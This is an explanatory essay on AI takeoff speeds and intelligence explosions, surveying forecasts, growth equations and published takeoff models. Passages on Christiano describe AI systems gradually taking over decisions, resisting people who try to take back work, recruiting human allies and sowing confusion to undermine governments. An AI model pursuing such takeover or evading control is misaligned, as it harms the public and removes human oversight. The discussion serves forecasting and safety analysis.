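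The new method would therefore look worse than language models for most of its development, and few people would use it or pay for it. By the time it could do things that language models cannot, its developers would be almost finished, and they might build a superintelligence before they had a product to sell. Byrnes doesn't rule out a single training run that goes from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman within a week.

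None of this requires the AI to improve itself. Many forecasters expect AI to get harder to improve, but they expect the effort put into improving it, the other term in Bostrom's ratio, to rise even faster. Byrnes instead expects the right method to make improvement so easy that ordinary effort would be enough for a sudden jump.

A superintelligence that came from a single discovery would be unforeseen, and the signs that governments watch for would be missing. Knowing where every large data centre is would help only a little, because the relevant research would consist of small experiments and published papers, much of it by people who describe their work as a safer alternative to language models.

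### Objections to Byrnes's scenario

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely arrive long after they first become possible, but he gives a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody has proved it despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, although the proof might turn out to be elegant.

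Seventeen months later, that example became evidence against him. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to 76,000. Byrnes had described language models as research aids like search engines, and had suggested that they were naturally limited to existing human knowledge. The proof is strong evidence against both views. It doesn't refute his prediction that language models will never run a billion-dollar company unaided, since mathematics gives much clearer feedback than business does. But it makes language models more likely to help find any new method, and the companies that own the best models can run thousands of copies of them. Byrnes has said that he wouldn't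 much mind being wrong about who makes the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a more serious difficulty in a reply under the essay. He accepts that a much more efficient method may exist, but expects people to find an inefficient version first. This version might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain to match a top expert. That is too much for a basement, but a large company could run it in its existing data centres, perhaps combined with a language model. Greenblatt therefore expects somebody with a huge cluster of chips to use the new method to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

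Whether Byrnes is right depends on how well a half-finished version works. One reader pointed out that evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's algorithm contains twenty innovations, for example, a system with ten of them should already be useful. Another replied that engineers may not find the parts in evolution's order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though steam engines developed gradually. Byrnes answers that the early versions may well work, but no better than language models, so people will ignore them.

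The board game Go offers some evidence about how fast a system of this kind passes through the human range. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without studying human games, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player at hour 15 to somewhat above the best at hour 40. That speed is consistent with the sudden jump Byrnes describes. However, Greenblatt notes that the final version was larger and trained for much longer, and that earlier programs had taken years to get through the same range.

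He also estimated how much computation the climb would take, measuring skill in standard deviations above the average player. Each tenfold increase in computation added about two to four standard deviations. Going from a skilled player, at two, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5, would then take about 30 to 300 times as much computation. For general AI near the level of top experts, he expects each tenfold increase to add only about 1.2. If that rate held for the whole climb, it would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation. A group with ten chips could find thirty times as many, but finding 40,000 times as many would make it very noticeable.

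A new method might also arrive soon without causing a jump. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years for the next one is

a / (a + t)

The chance of waiting less than *t* years therefore reaches 25% when *t* is a third of *a*. The design behind language models dates from 2017, nine years earlier, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figure is about five years. Both estimates are rough because each comes from a single past interval.

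Alexander thinks the new method would probably continue the existing trend rather than cause a jump above it. Companies have little reason to risk an untried approach while the current one still improves with scale. When it stops improving, they will try the alternatives they already have, and progress will resume from where it stalled. Earlier changes of method followed this pattern, but all of those methods needed more and more computation to give good results. If the next one does not, the amount of computation available will no longer limit progress to the old trend.

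### A worse version usually comes first

Greenblatt's reply applies an argument that Christiano had made about technology in general. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so somebody will usually make it first. A slightly worse version of a superintelligence would speed up the economy almost as much as the full version and give its owner almost as much military strength. By the time anyone built the full superintelligence, its predecessors would already have transformed the world, and its owner's rivals would have systems nearly as good.

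The argument assumes that a slightly worse version is worth slightly less. This is true of most products, including aeroplanes and computer chips, but not of a nuclear pile just short of a chain reaction or a proof with one wrong step. The argument also assumes that people have time to use the worse version. If a company goes from useful to superhuman AI in six months, the earlier versions will exist but will hardly have changed anything outside the company.

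Christiano never thought the argument was conclusive. Alexander's account of the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Christiano as taking up Hanson's side, but says he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### How fast a "slow" takeoff is

Christiano chose his yardstick for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, to make the disagreement testable. He expected the same pattern for longer periods, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. In annual growth rates, these doublings are:

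| Time for world output to double | Growth each year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes four years in which the world economy grows 19% a year, about twice as fast as China's did during its boom. If output doubled in eight years, then in four, then in two and then in one, it would be 16 times as large after 15 years. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI will affect the world *sooner*, because earlier, weaker systems will already be changing it.

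Alexander makes the same point in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* by comparing AI progress with the face of Mount Everest. The height changes only slightly from one point to the next, but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, checked whether the economy had ever failed the test. It searched estimates of world output going back thousands of years for any doubling without an earlier one that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Estimates for such early periods are little better than guesses, so a fast takeoff would have almost no reliable precedent.

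The test has a practical weakness because its result comes late. Economists would learn that a takeoff had been fast only once output was already doubling within a year. In Byrnes's scenario, the superintelligence exists before its developers have sold anything, so growth figures would give no warning.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in individual technologies. In a 2020 study, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked people to suggest inventions that might have broken sharply with the past. They then collected records for nearly forty trends, including building heights, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives by weight.

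For each trend, they fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier records. When a new record exceeded the trend, they worked out how many years of progress at the earlier rate the excess represented. For example, if the longest ship had been growing by a metre a year and someone launched one 150 metres longer than the trend predicted, that would count as a jump of 150 years. They called a jump large if it was more than 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out from it.

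Ten events passed both tests, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another five produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years.

Large jumps are therefore real but rare, and they are probably rarer in general than in this sample, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. The results also depend on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power for their weight, but not clearly ahead for their cost. Some of the jumps also had little to do with discovery. People could have built a ship the size of the *Great Eastern* somewhat earlier if anyone had been willing to pay for it.

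The study is also an uncertain guide to AI because it measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. A century of progress in shipbuilding may add only a few hundred metres to a ship's length, but AI moves so much faster that far smaller jumps would matter. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can do doubles every seven months, as METR found, then a jump of three years would make those tasks about 35 times as long. That jump would be too small to count as even moderate in the study, and Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in cybersecurity is smaller still. A century of progress at METR's rate would be about 170 doublings, which no one's scenario requires. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence of how often AI might jump by three years.

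None of the forty or so technologies could help design its own successor, either. A longer bridge, for example, does not make engineers better at building bridges. If AI can help design its successor, AI progress might accelerate sharply without any single discovery.

### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano has long thought that people could lose control of AI gradually. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he imagined people handing more and more work to AI systems until the systems were equivalent to 100 billion employees. By then the systems together would be much more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried to take the work back. Each step might look sensible, and the takeover would not happen on any particular day.

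In 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and from 9 to 11 November he gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, on alignment, oversight and coordination (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying at the start of the first lecture that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions, and that people who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought a takeover was "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as possible. In the second lecture, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that such a system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether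 AI, a company or the government was causing the trouble.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he spoke as a private citizen and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%. The second figure is lower partly because he hopes that developers will slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him on the laboratories' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." He wants them to wait until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

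These are Christiano's own judgments, and he did not derive them from a published model. They carry some weight because he had spent years arguing against a sudden leap. They also don't depend on a secret discovery. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages in which Christiano says his main short-term worry is the growing automation of AI research inside the companies that already lead the field. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the dates, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

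Other people who disagree about speed have also moved closer together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) had expected a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and the more sceptical researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%, but they agreed that even the lower figure called for serious planning.

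Christiano's new dates fit badly with his old definition of a slow takeoff. World output has been growing at about 3% a year, while a four-year doubling requires 19%. If a superintelligence arrived by November 2027 and the economy began to double every year soon afterwards, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. By his definition, the takeoff would be fast unless factories, laws and habits held the economy back for several years after the superintelligence arrived. He told Patel there was "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth.

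## How AI that improves AI could speed up, and what limits it

If every improvement to an AI helps its makers find the next one sooner, progress speeds up even when all the ideas are ordinary. But later ideas are usually harder to find, and a new model takes months to train, so the speed-up isn't guaranteed.

### Going round the loop

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a different mix of training data would make its model better at mathematics. Researchers, or AI agents working for them, write the code, train small models on each mix and compare the results. If the new mix helps, they try it on larger models, because some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. Engineers combine the ideas that still work and train the laboratory's next model. After testing, the laboratory uses the new model for some of the work on its successor.

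OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents were writing code and running experiments, but people still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which AI agents did the research on their own, designing every experiment, after people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result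 did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models. If an idea fails at that stage, it doesn't improve the next model, and the loop of AI improving AI remains incomplete.

The new model also has to be better at AI research, and being better at other things doesn't guarantee that. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better agents while its method for improving them stays the same. Progress is then steady, but the agents' gains don't make further gains easier.

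### Software, chip design and chip production

Better algorithms are only one way for AI to improve AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three loops with very different delays:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, training data and ways of using models | About 3 months to train a leading model | 10¹² times |
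| Chip design | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

The gains are very rough estimates, measured in effective computing power. For software, Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top humans will take 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times as many as a person's brain uses while learning. Closing that gap would be a gain of 10⁵. Forethought guesses that software could go beyond the brain by another factor of 10⁷, for a total gain of 10¹². That is about 40 doublings, so even a rapid software loop could run for a long time before it reached such a limit.

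Forethought expects AI to take over software research before chip design and production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have detailed records of how their own staff do it. Chip designers often pass their knowledge from person to person inside firms the AI companies don't own, and have to test their designs in the physical world. Automating chip production would also take capable robots, which have improved more slowly than software.

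The loops can add to each other. If software research alone can't sustain an acceleration, better chips might make up the difference, and later more factories might too. But an explosion that depended on factories would take years to start, and outsiders could see the construction. The software loop could surprise people the most, because a laboratory could run it in existing data centres. Most of the mathematical work is therefore about whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, meaning one driven by better algorithms alone, with the same stock of chips.

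### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research turns into new technology. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent studies apply it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A doubled about every nine months.

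The power λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is normally below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52% faster. The power β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage by which efficiency rises in a given time:

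growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, the top of the fraction is constant while the bottom rises, so growth slows. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% longer than the last. In agriculture, computer chips and drug development, firms have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is equal to the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

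growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Since C is fixed, only the power of A affects whether the growth rate changes. The rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. In the original equation for dA/dt, A now has the power 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when the growth rate rises.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then when efficiency doubles, the larger workforce makes progress 52% faster, but ideas also become harder to find, which cuts that new speed by 29%. Progress is then about 7% faster than before, and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If β is 0.8 instead, the cut is 43%, which more than cancels the gain from the larger workforce, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

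These differences look small, but they compound. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

| Doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.6 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth | 4.5 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth | 3.2 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten together | 45 months | 60 months | 121 months |

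Researchers call λ divided by β the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. It is 1.2 in the accelerating example and 0.75 in the slowing one. (Ord uses r for the whole power 1 + λ − β.) Published estimates of r for AI mostly centre above 1, but their ranges are wide enough to include both examples.

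### The first jump and the weakest link

Even a loop with r below 1 could cause a large burst of progress, because automation would first increase the workforce enormously. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate comes from dividing the number of tokens OpenAI's chips can generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the number an AI model uses on a research task that would fill a person's working day, about 500,000. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

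Suppose, more cautiously, that automation multiplied research labour by only 100. With λ at 0.6, progress would become about 16 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take six months would take less than two weeks. In the slowing example, each later doubling would take 15% longer than the one before. The laboratory would still complete about 20 doublings, a millionfold gain in efficiency, in a little over three years before its pace fell back to its original rate.

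That calculation leaves out almost everything that could slow progress. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked equations like this against growth of a few per cent a year, and that the equations may not hold for such huge amounts of labour. Some problems have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available. AI researchers also need chips for experiments and data for training, and either could run short.

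People can also slow the loop. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If human review takes up 10% of the time needed to improve a model, and AI makes all the other work instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its AI writes code faster than its staff can review it.

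Cunningham and colleagues include such weak links in the condition for acceleration. They work out how much a 1% rise in A increases the speed of further progress through all paths combined. This total is the loop strength, and progress accelerates without outside help if it is above 1. In the simple case, existing software contributes 1 − β and AI labour contributes λ, so the loop strength is 1.1 in the accelerating example. But if software that is 1% more efficient yields only 0.5% more useful research labour, because people still have to do some of the work, the contribution from AI labour halves and the loop strength falls to 0.8. Progress would then slow down even though λ and β had not changed. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the real loop was still below the threshold in 2026.

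### Why generation time matters

If the accelerating example continued forever, its doublings would get so short that infinitely many would fit into about seven and a half years, and efficiency would reach infinity by the end of that time. Ord calls this singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally, because something the equation leaves out would stop it first.

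The equation treats every tiny improvement as if it immediately helped with the next one. Real improvements arrive in steps, because somebody has to find them, build them into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He compares the process to the howl from a microphone placed too near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

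Ord proved that growth in steps produces a singularity only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite time, and the improvements must add up to more than any fixed limit. If the generations take half a year, a quarter of a year, an eighth and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year. Adding the same modest amount of ability each time would be enough for a singularity. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows past any number of years, so there is no singularity no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

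Shorter doubling times are therefore not enough to make efficiency infinite in a finite time. If a laboratory trains one new model a year and makes its software 2 times as efficient in the first year, 4 times in the second, 16 times in the third and 256 times in the fourth, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. Growth is much faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite after any number of years. Ord finds that this kind of growth is the normal result when steps take a fixed time, whereas the usual equations cannot produce it.

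### Infinity in four years, or a factor of 32

Four decades earlier, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of machine learning theory, had described a loop in which each generation takes less time than the one before. Ord gives a simplified version. Computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on those computers then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. This endless series of doublings adds up to four years, at which point the computers would become infinitely fast.

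Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, which is about how long it takes to train a leading model today:

| Doubling | Time elapsed with no minimum | Time elapsed with a 3-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 36 months | 36 months |
| Third | 42 months | 42 months |
| Fourth | 45 months | 45 months |
| Fifth | 46.5 months | 48 months |
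| Sixth | 47.25 months | 51 months |

With the minimum in place, the computers have doubled in speed five times after four years, making them 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. They then keep doubling every three months, which is still a factor of 16 each year. The two scenarios are identical for the first 45 months, so no one could tell from measurements taken during that time which was under way.

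In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) modeled a slower speed-up in more detail. He assumed that computing costs initially halved every four years, and that the halving would speed up in proportion to the number of human and artificial computer scientists. If society spent enough each year to add machines equivalent to a tenth of the original scientific community, the equations reached infinity after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortened this to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much lengthened it to 21.5. He explained that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected the scientific community to become at least 100 times as large over the 11 years.

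The three-month minimum might not last. Chan and colleagues mention that a laboratory can keep training one model instead of starting again each time, and that more efficient methods would shorten the main training run. An agent can rewrite the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI may greatly reduce the time each kind of improvement takes, but each probably has some minimum.

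Ord thinks an explosion might therefore go through several phases. Progress would start at the steady pace set by human researchers, speed up as AI shortened the time each generation took, and settle at a much faster steady pace once that time could get no shorter. It would then level off as the possible improvements ran out. This could happen far below the limits of intelligence, for example because a particular type of neural network could not be improved further.

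Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar speed limit with a different model. He calculates a reproduction number, like the one for an infection, which compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder later research becomes. Improvements build on each other if the number is above 1. But if it is 1.5, for example, a laboratory can at most multiply a gain by 1.5 in each development cycle, even if it hires more people and buys more chips. To go faster, it has to shorten the cycle or raise the number.

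In Burtsev's model, the loop could also start without anyone noticing. Just above the threshold, the extra acceleration is so slight that it looks like ordinary progress, which can be fast for other reasons, such as more chips. No single company needs to be over the threshold, either. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published ideas and shared tools, their combined number is 1.1. Self-amplifying progress could then begin across the industry even if every company had correctly measured its own loop as too weak.

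### More researchers or better ones

These models describe efficiency more directly than intelligence. When A doubles in the Jones equation, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the equation doesn't include any increase in each researcher's intelligence. Ord says such a model shows an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly an explosion of labour.

A larger workforce is not in itself a superintelligence. A million copies of a good researcher would get through a vast amount of work, but Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. They also point out that the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs a model, whereas the existing estimates of r measure how efficiently developers train one. To use those estimates, they have to assume that the effective workforce grows in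 direct proportion to training efficiency, which they call questionable.

The error could go either way. Ord regards the efficiency models as a kind of lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive. Solomonoff thought that a machine with many times a person's capacity would get far more done than an equivalent number of separate scientists, because its parts could share what they knew in full detail, while people have to explain their ideas to each other in words.

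No agreed scale of intelligence exists to settle the matter, and some common measures can rise sharply even when little has changed. If an AI's failure rate on one kind of task falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, the average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the failure rate reaches zero, that average becomes infinite, although the AI has only learned to do those tasks without mistakes. Ord thinks METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete behaves somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work.

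### What Good's "unquestionably" left out

I. J. Good inferred that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite this inference as an example of treating fully automating AI research as enough to guarantee acceleration.

His conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Suppose that each machine designs a better one, but the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next is 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original. If the gains instead stay at 10% but each new design takes twice as long as the last, progress continues but soon becomes too slow to notice.

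Good therefore needed further assumptions about how hard the next improvement is to find, how much the better machine helps, and how long it takes to build. He also had to assume that chips, data and experiments would keep up. In the Jones model, most of this depends on whether λ is greater than β, which only measurement can settle. By Good's definition, the machine surpasses people at AI research, but real laboratories can't take that for granted.

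His conclusion is better supported if "explosion" just means very rapid progress, which is how he had used "explosively" in 1962. Millions of tireless expert researchers might well sustain such progress for a few years, even if each doubling took longer than the last. That would still depend on the supply of chips and on work that AI can't do, so "probably" is more accurate than "unquestionably".

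### Too fast without a singularity

Even without a singularity, AI-driven progress could still be hard to respond to. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. The curve of progress would keep its shape, but each year would bring what used to be a decade's worth of advances. A government elected for four years would see forty years' worth of progress before the next election.

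Solomonoff listed a century of developments, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked his readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He was not confident that people would cope. He wrote that they had still not done very well at deciding what to do with nuclear energy, even after decades.

Some institutions can work faster with AI's help, but others run on fixed timetables. Anthropic observes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward when the constitution sets the date. According to Chan and colleagues, legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so it would be too late to start preparing once an intelligence explosion had begun.

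The outside world would also delay some effects of a superintelligence, because engineers would still need time to test new materials, build supply chains and satisfy regulators. But these delays can hold back defences more than dangers. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one by one.

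## What the published takeoff models predict

The equations for self-improving AI can give an explosion or a slowdown, depending on the inputs. Since 2023, several research groups have estimated those inputs and calculated how long a takeoff might last. They disagree about the speed, and all of them had to guess some of the most important inputs.

### Davidson's compute-centric model (2023)

Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed takeoff models for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he asked whether human-level AI would be "a bolt from the blue" or whether nearly as capable AI would exist many years earlier. To answer this, he estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. Most of this period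 comes before Bostrom's takeoff, which starts at human level.

The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars might be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI would already be transforming the economy. Companies that used a 20% AI wherever it was profitable could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing in a training run with the quality of the software:

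effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that training an AI for all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one for 20% of them, although anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The rest of the model works out how quickly developers would cross that gap. Davidson's full report gives the answer in stages:

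| What the calculation includes | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rough growth in human investment, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| A more careful account of human investment | 12 years |
| AI speeding up research and the economy along the way | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs | 3 years |

The runs varied widely around that median, with a tenth taking less than ten months and another tenth more than twelve years. The result depends heavily on how hard human-level AI is to build. If it is fairly easy, the gap can't be very large, and a developer could cross much of it just by giving one training run a bigger share of the world's chips.

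Davidson expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year. Human-level AI would multiply software research effort by more than ten, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

The model's median date for full automation was 2043, but effective compute then grew much faster than Davidson had assumed. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* replaced his growth rate of about 2.5 times a year with a newer estimate of about 12 times, which moved the predicted date to around 2030.

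Davidson also assumed that abilities rise continuously with research effort, so the model can't produce a sudden jump from a new method. For his personal estimates, he adjusted the model's results by eye, partly to allow for such jumps. He put about a 3% chance on AI going from 20% to 100% of tasks within roughly five weeks.

### GATE and the economy (March 2025)

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how rising automation would affect investment and growth. Its first part converts spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute, the second converts effective compute into the share of work that AI can do, and the third calculates how much the economy then produces. Part of that output is reinvested in AI, and the cycle repeats. The model also includes constraints that slow this cycle, such as the cost of expanding factories quickly, limits on energy, and the heat that vast amounts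 of computing would release into the environment.

The model assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions, knows how AI will develop, and chooses whatever gives people the most consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the best AI investment for 2025 would be $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The planner spends so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do much of their work.

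Real investors don't know how AI will develop, and they can't capture all the benefits of the research they fund. The model has optional settings that account for both problems. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, the economy can grow explosively while reinvesting more than a fifth of its yearly output in AI, even when it is uncertain how much work AI can automate.

GATE is much less useful for the last part of the takeoff. It measures AI ability as the share of existing work that AI can do, which cannot exceed 100%. With median settings, it reaches human-level AI in 2034, but it does not represent an AI that does things no person can do.

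### Eth and Davidson's estimates of r (March 2025)

Whether a software intelligence explosion happens depends largely on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of which Epoch AI had made by comparing gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers:

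| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best use of limited resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from trial and error with less data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They considered Epoch AI's figure for image recognition the most relevant of its figures, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general, 4, is cruder. It was calculated by dividing the yearly efficiency gain of typical algorithms for large problems, 28%, by the yearly growth in the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7%.

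These figures leave out improvements that make AI more capable rather than cheaper, and gains from methods applied after the main training. Including both, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had made the earlier gains while their supply of chips was growing rapidly. In a software intelligence explosion, that supply is fixed. If past progress really came from new chips and the experiments they allowed, more AI researchers would help much less.

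Suppose software efficiency takes a month to double when AI first does all the research. At the low end of the range, with r at 0.7, the next three doublings take 41, 55 and 74 days, and efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. At the high end, with r at 3, they take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Eth and Davidson thought an explosion "at least decently likely" and stressed that it would need only ordinary improvements that feed into one another, not a sudden jump in ability.

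### The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027 (April 2025)

*AI 2027* presents its forecast as a story with two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like.

The calculation behind the story starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that programs as well as a company's best engineer but runs much faster and in many copies. The forecasters listed the milestones between this and superintelligence. For each gap, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up research at that stage. For example, if people alone would need ten years and AI makes the work 20 times as fast on average, the gap takes six months. They estimated that research would go 5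 times as fast with the superhuman coder and 417 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

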